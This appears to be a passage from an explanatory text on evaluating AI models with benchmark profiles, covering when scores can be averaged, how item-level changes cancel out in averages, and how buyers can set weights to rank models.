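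If S1, S2 and S3 test the same ability, an evaluator can average them into one column. The combined score passes because its reliability, 0.84, is higher than the share of its true variance that the total explains, 0.63. So a good profile may include some averages, as long as each one combines benchmarks that measure much the same thing.

A score that fails Haberman's test can still be useful. The test concerns differences between models, but a buyer may only need to know whether a model is good enough. The S2 scores show that all three models answer about 96 percent of the questions correctly, even though they can't show which model is best.

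### What each column still averages away

The columns of a profile are averages too. In the experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, scores on individual questions typically changed about ten times as much as the benchmark averages did. Reynolds explains the gap by separating improvements from declines. Let *F*⁺ be the total improvement divided by the number of items, and *F*⁻ the total decline divided by the same number. Then

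net change = *F*⁺ − *F*⁻

item-level change = *F*⁺ + *F*⁻

If a model's results matched the medians in that experiment, its benchmark score would rise by only 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its item-level change would be 0.0678. Its improvements would total 0.0373 and its declines 0.0305, so the declines would cancel more than four fifths of the improvements.

Measures of change can also miss problems. In another of Reynolds's examples, a model has an expected loss of 0.8 on ten of a test's 100 items, both before and after an alteration. Both measures of change are zero, yet the model still does badly on those ten items. To find such failures, a user needs the results for each item, which Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to publish.

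### Weights that users choose

Buyers with a profile still have to pick a model. Without guidance, they may average the columns by eye or count how many each model wins, making trade-offs that nobody has written down. A leaderboard can avoid this by publishing the profile and letting them set the weights.

In the three-model table, a buyer can rule out C if B is available, because B dominates it. The choice between A and B depends on how much weight the buyer gives U2.

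If the other four benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, the order changes with the weight on U2 as follows:

| Weight on U2 | Points elsewhere that offset one point on U2 | Order |
|---|---|---|
| less than 7% | less than 0.31 | A, B, C |
| 7% to 40% | 0.31 to 2.63 | B, A, C |
| more than 40% | more than 2.63 | B, C, A |

The plain average puts 20 percent on U2, which is in the middle band. Any weight between 7 and 40 percent gives the same order, so the buyer doesn't need to settle on an exact one. But the order also depends on the other weights. With 70 percent on U1, 10 percent on U2 and the rest split among the saturated benchmarks, A would beat B.

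A weighted average lets high scores offset low ones no matter who chooses the weights, so a buyer who can't accept a low score on U2 needs a two-stage rule. Reynolds points out that test results can't determine which errors are unacceptable or how much error to tolerate, because these are value judgments.

Being able to choose the weights also makes it easier to justify a decision after the fact. A seller could search for weights that favor its product, much as Rofin and colleagues searched for weights that favored systems on SuperGLUE. A buyer should therefore set the weights before looking at the scores.
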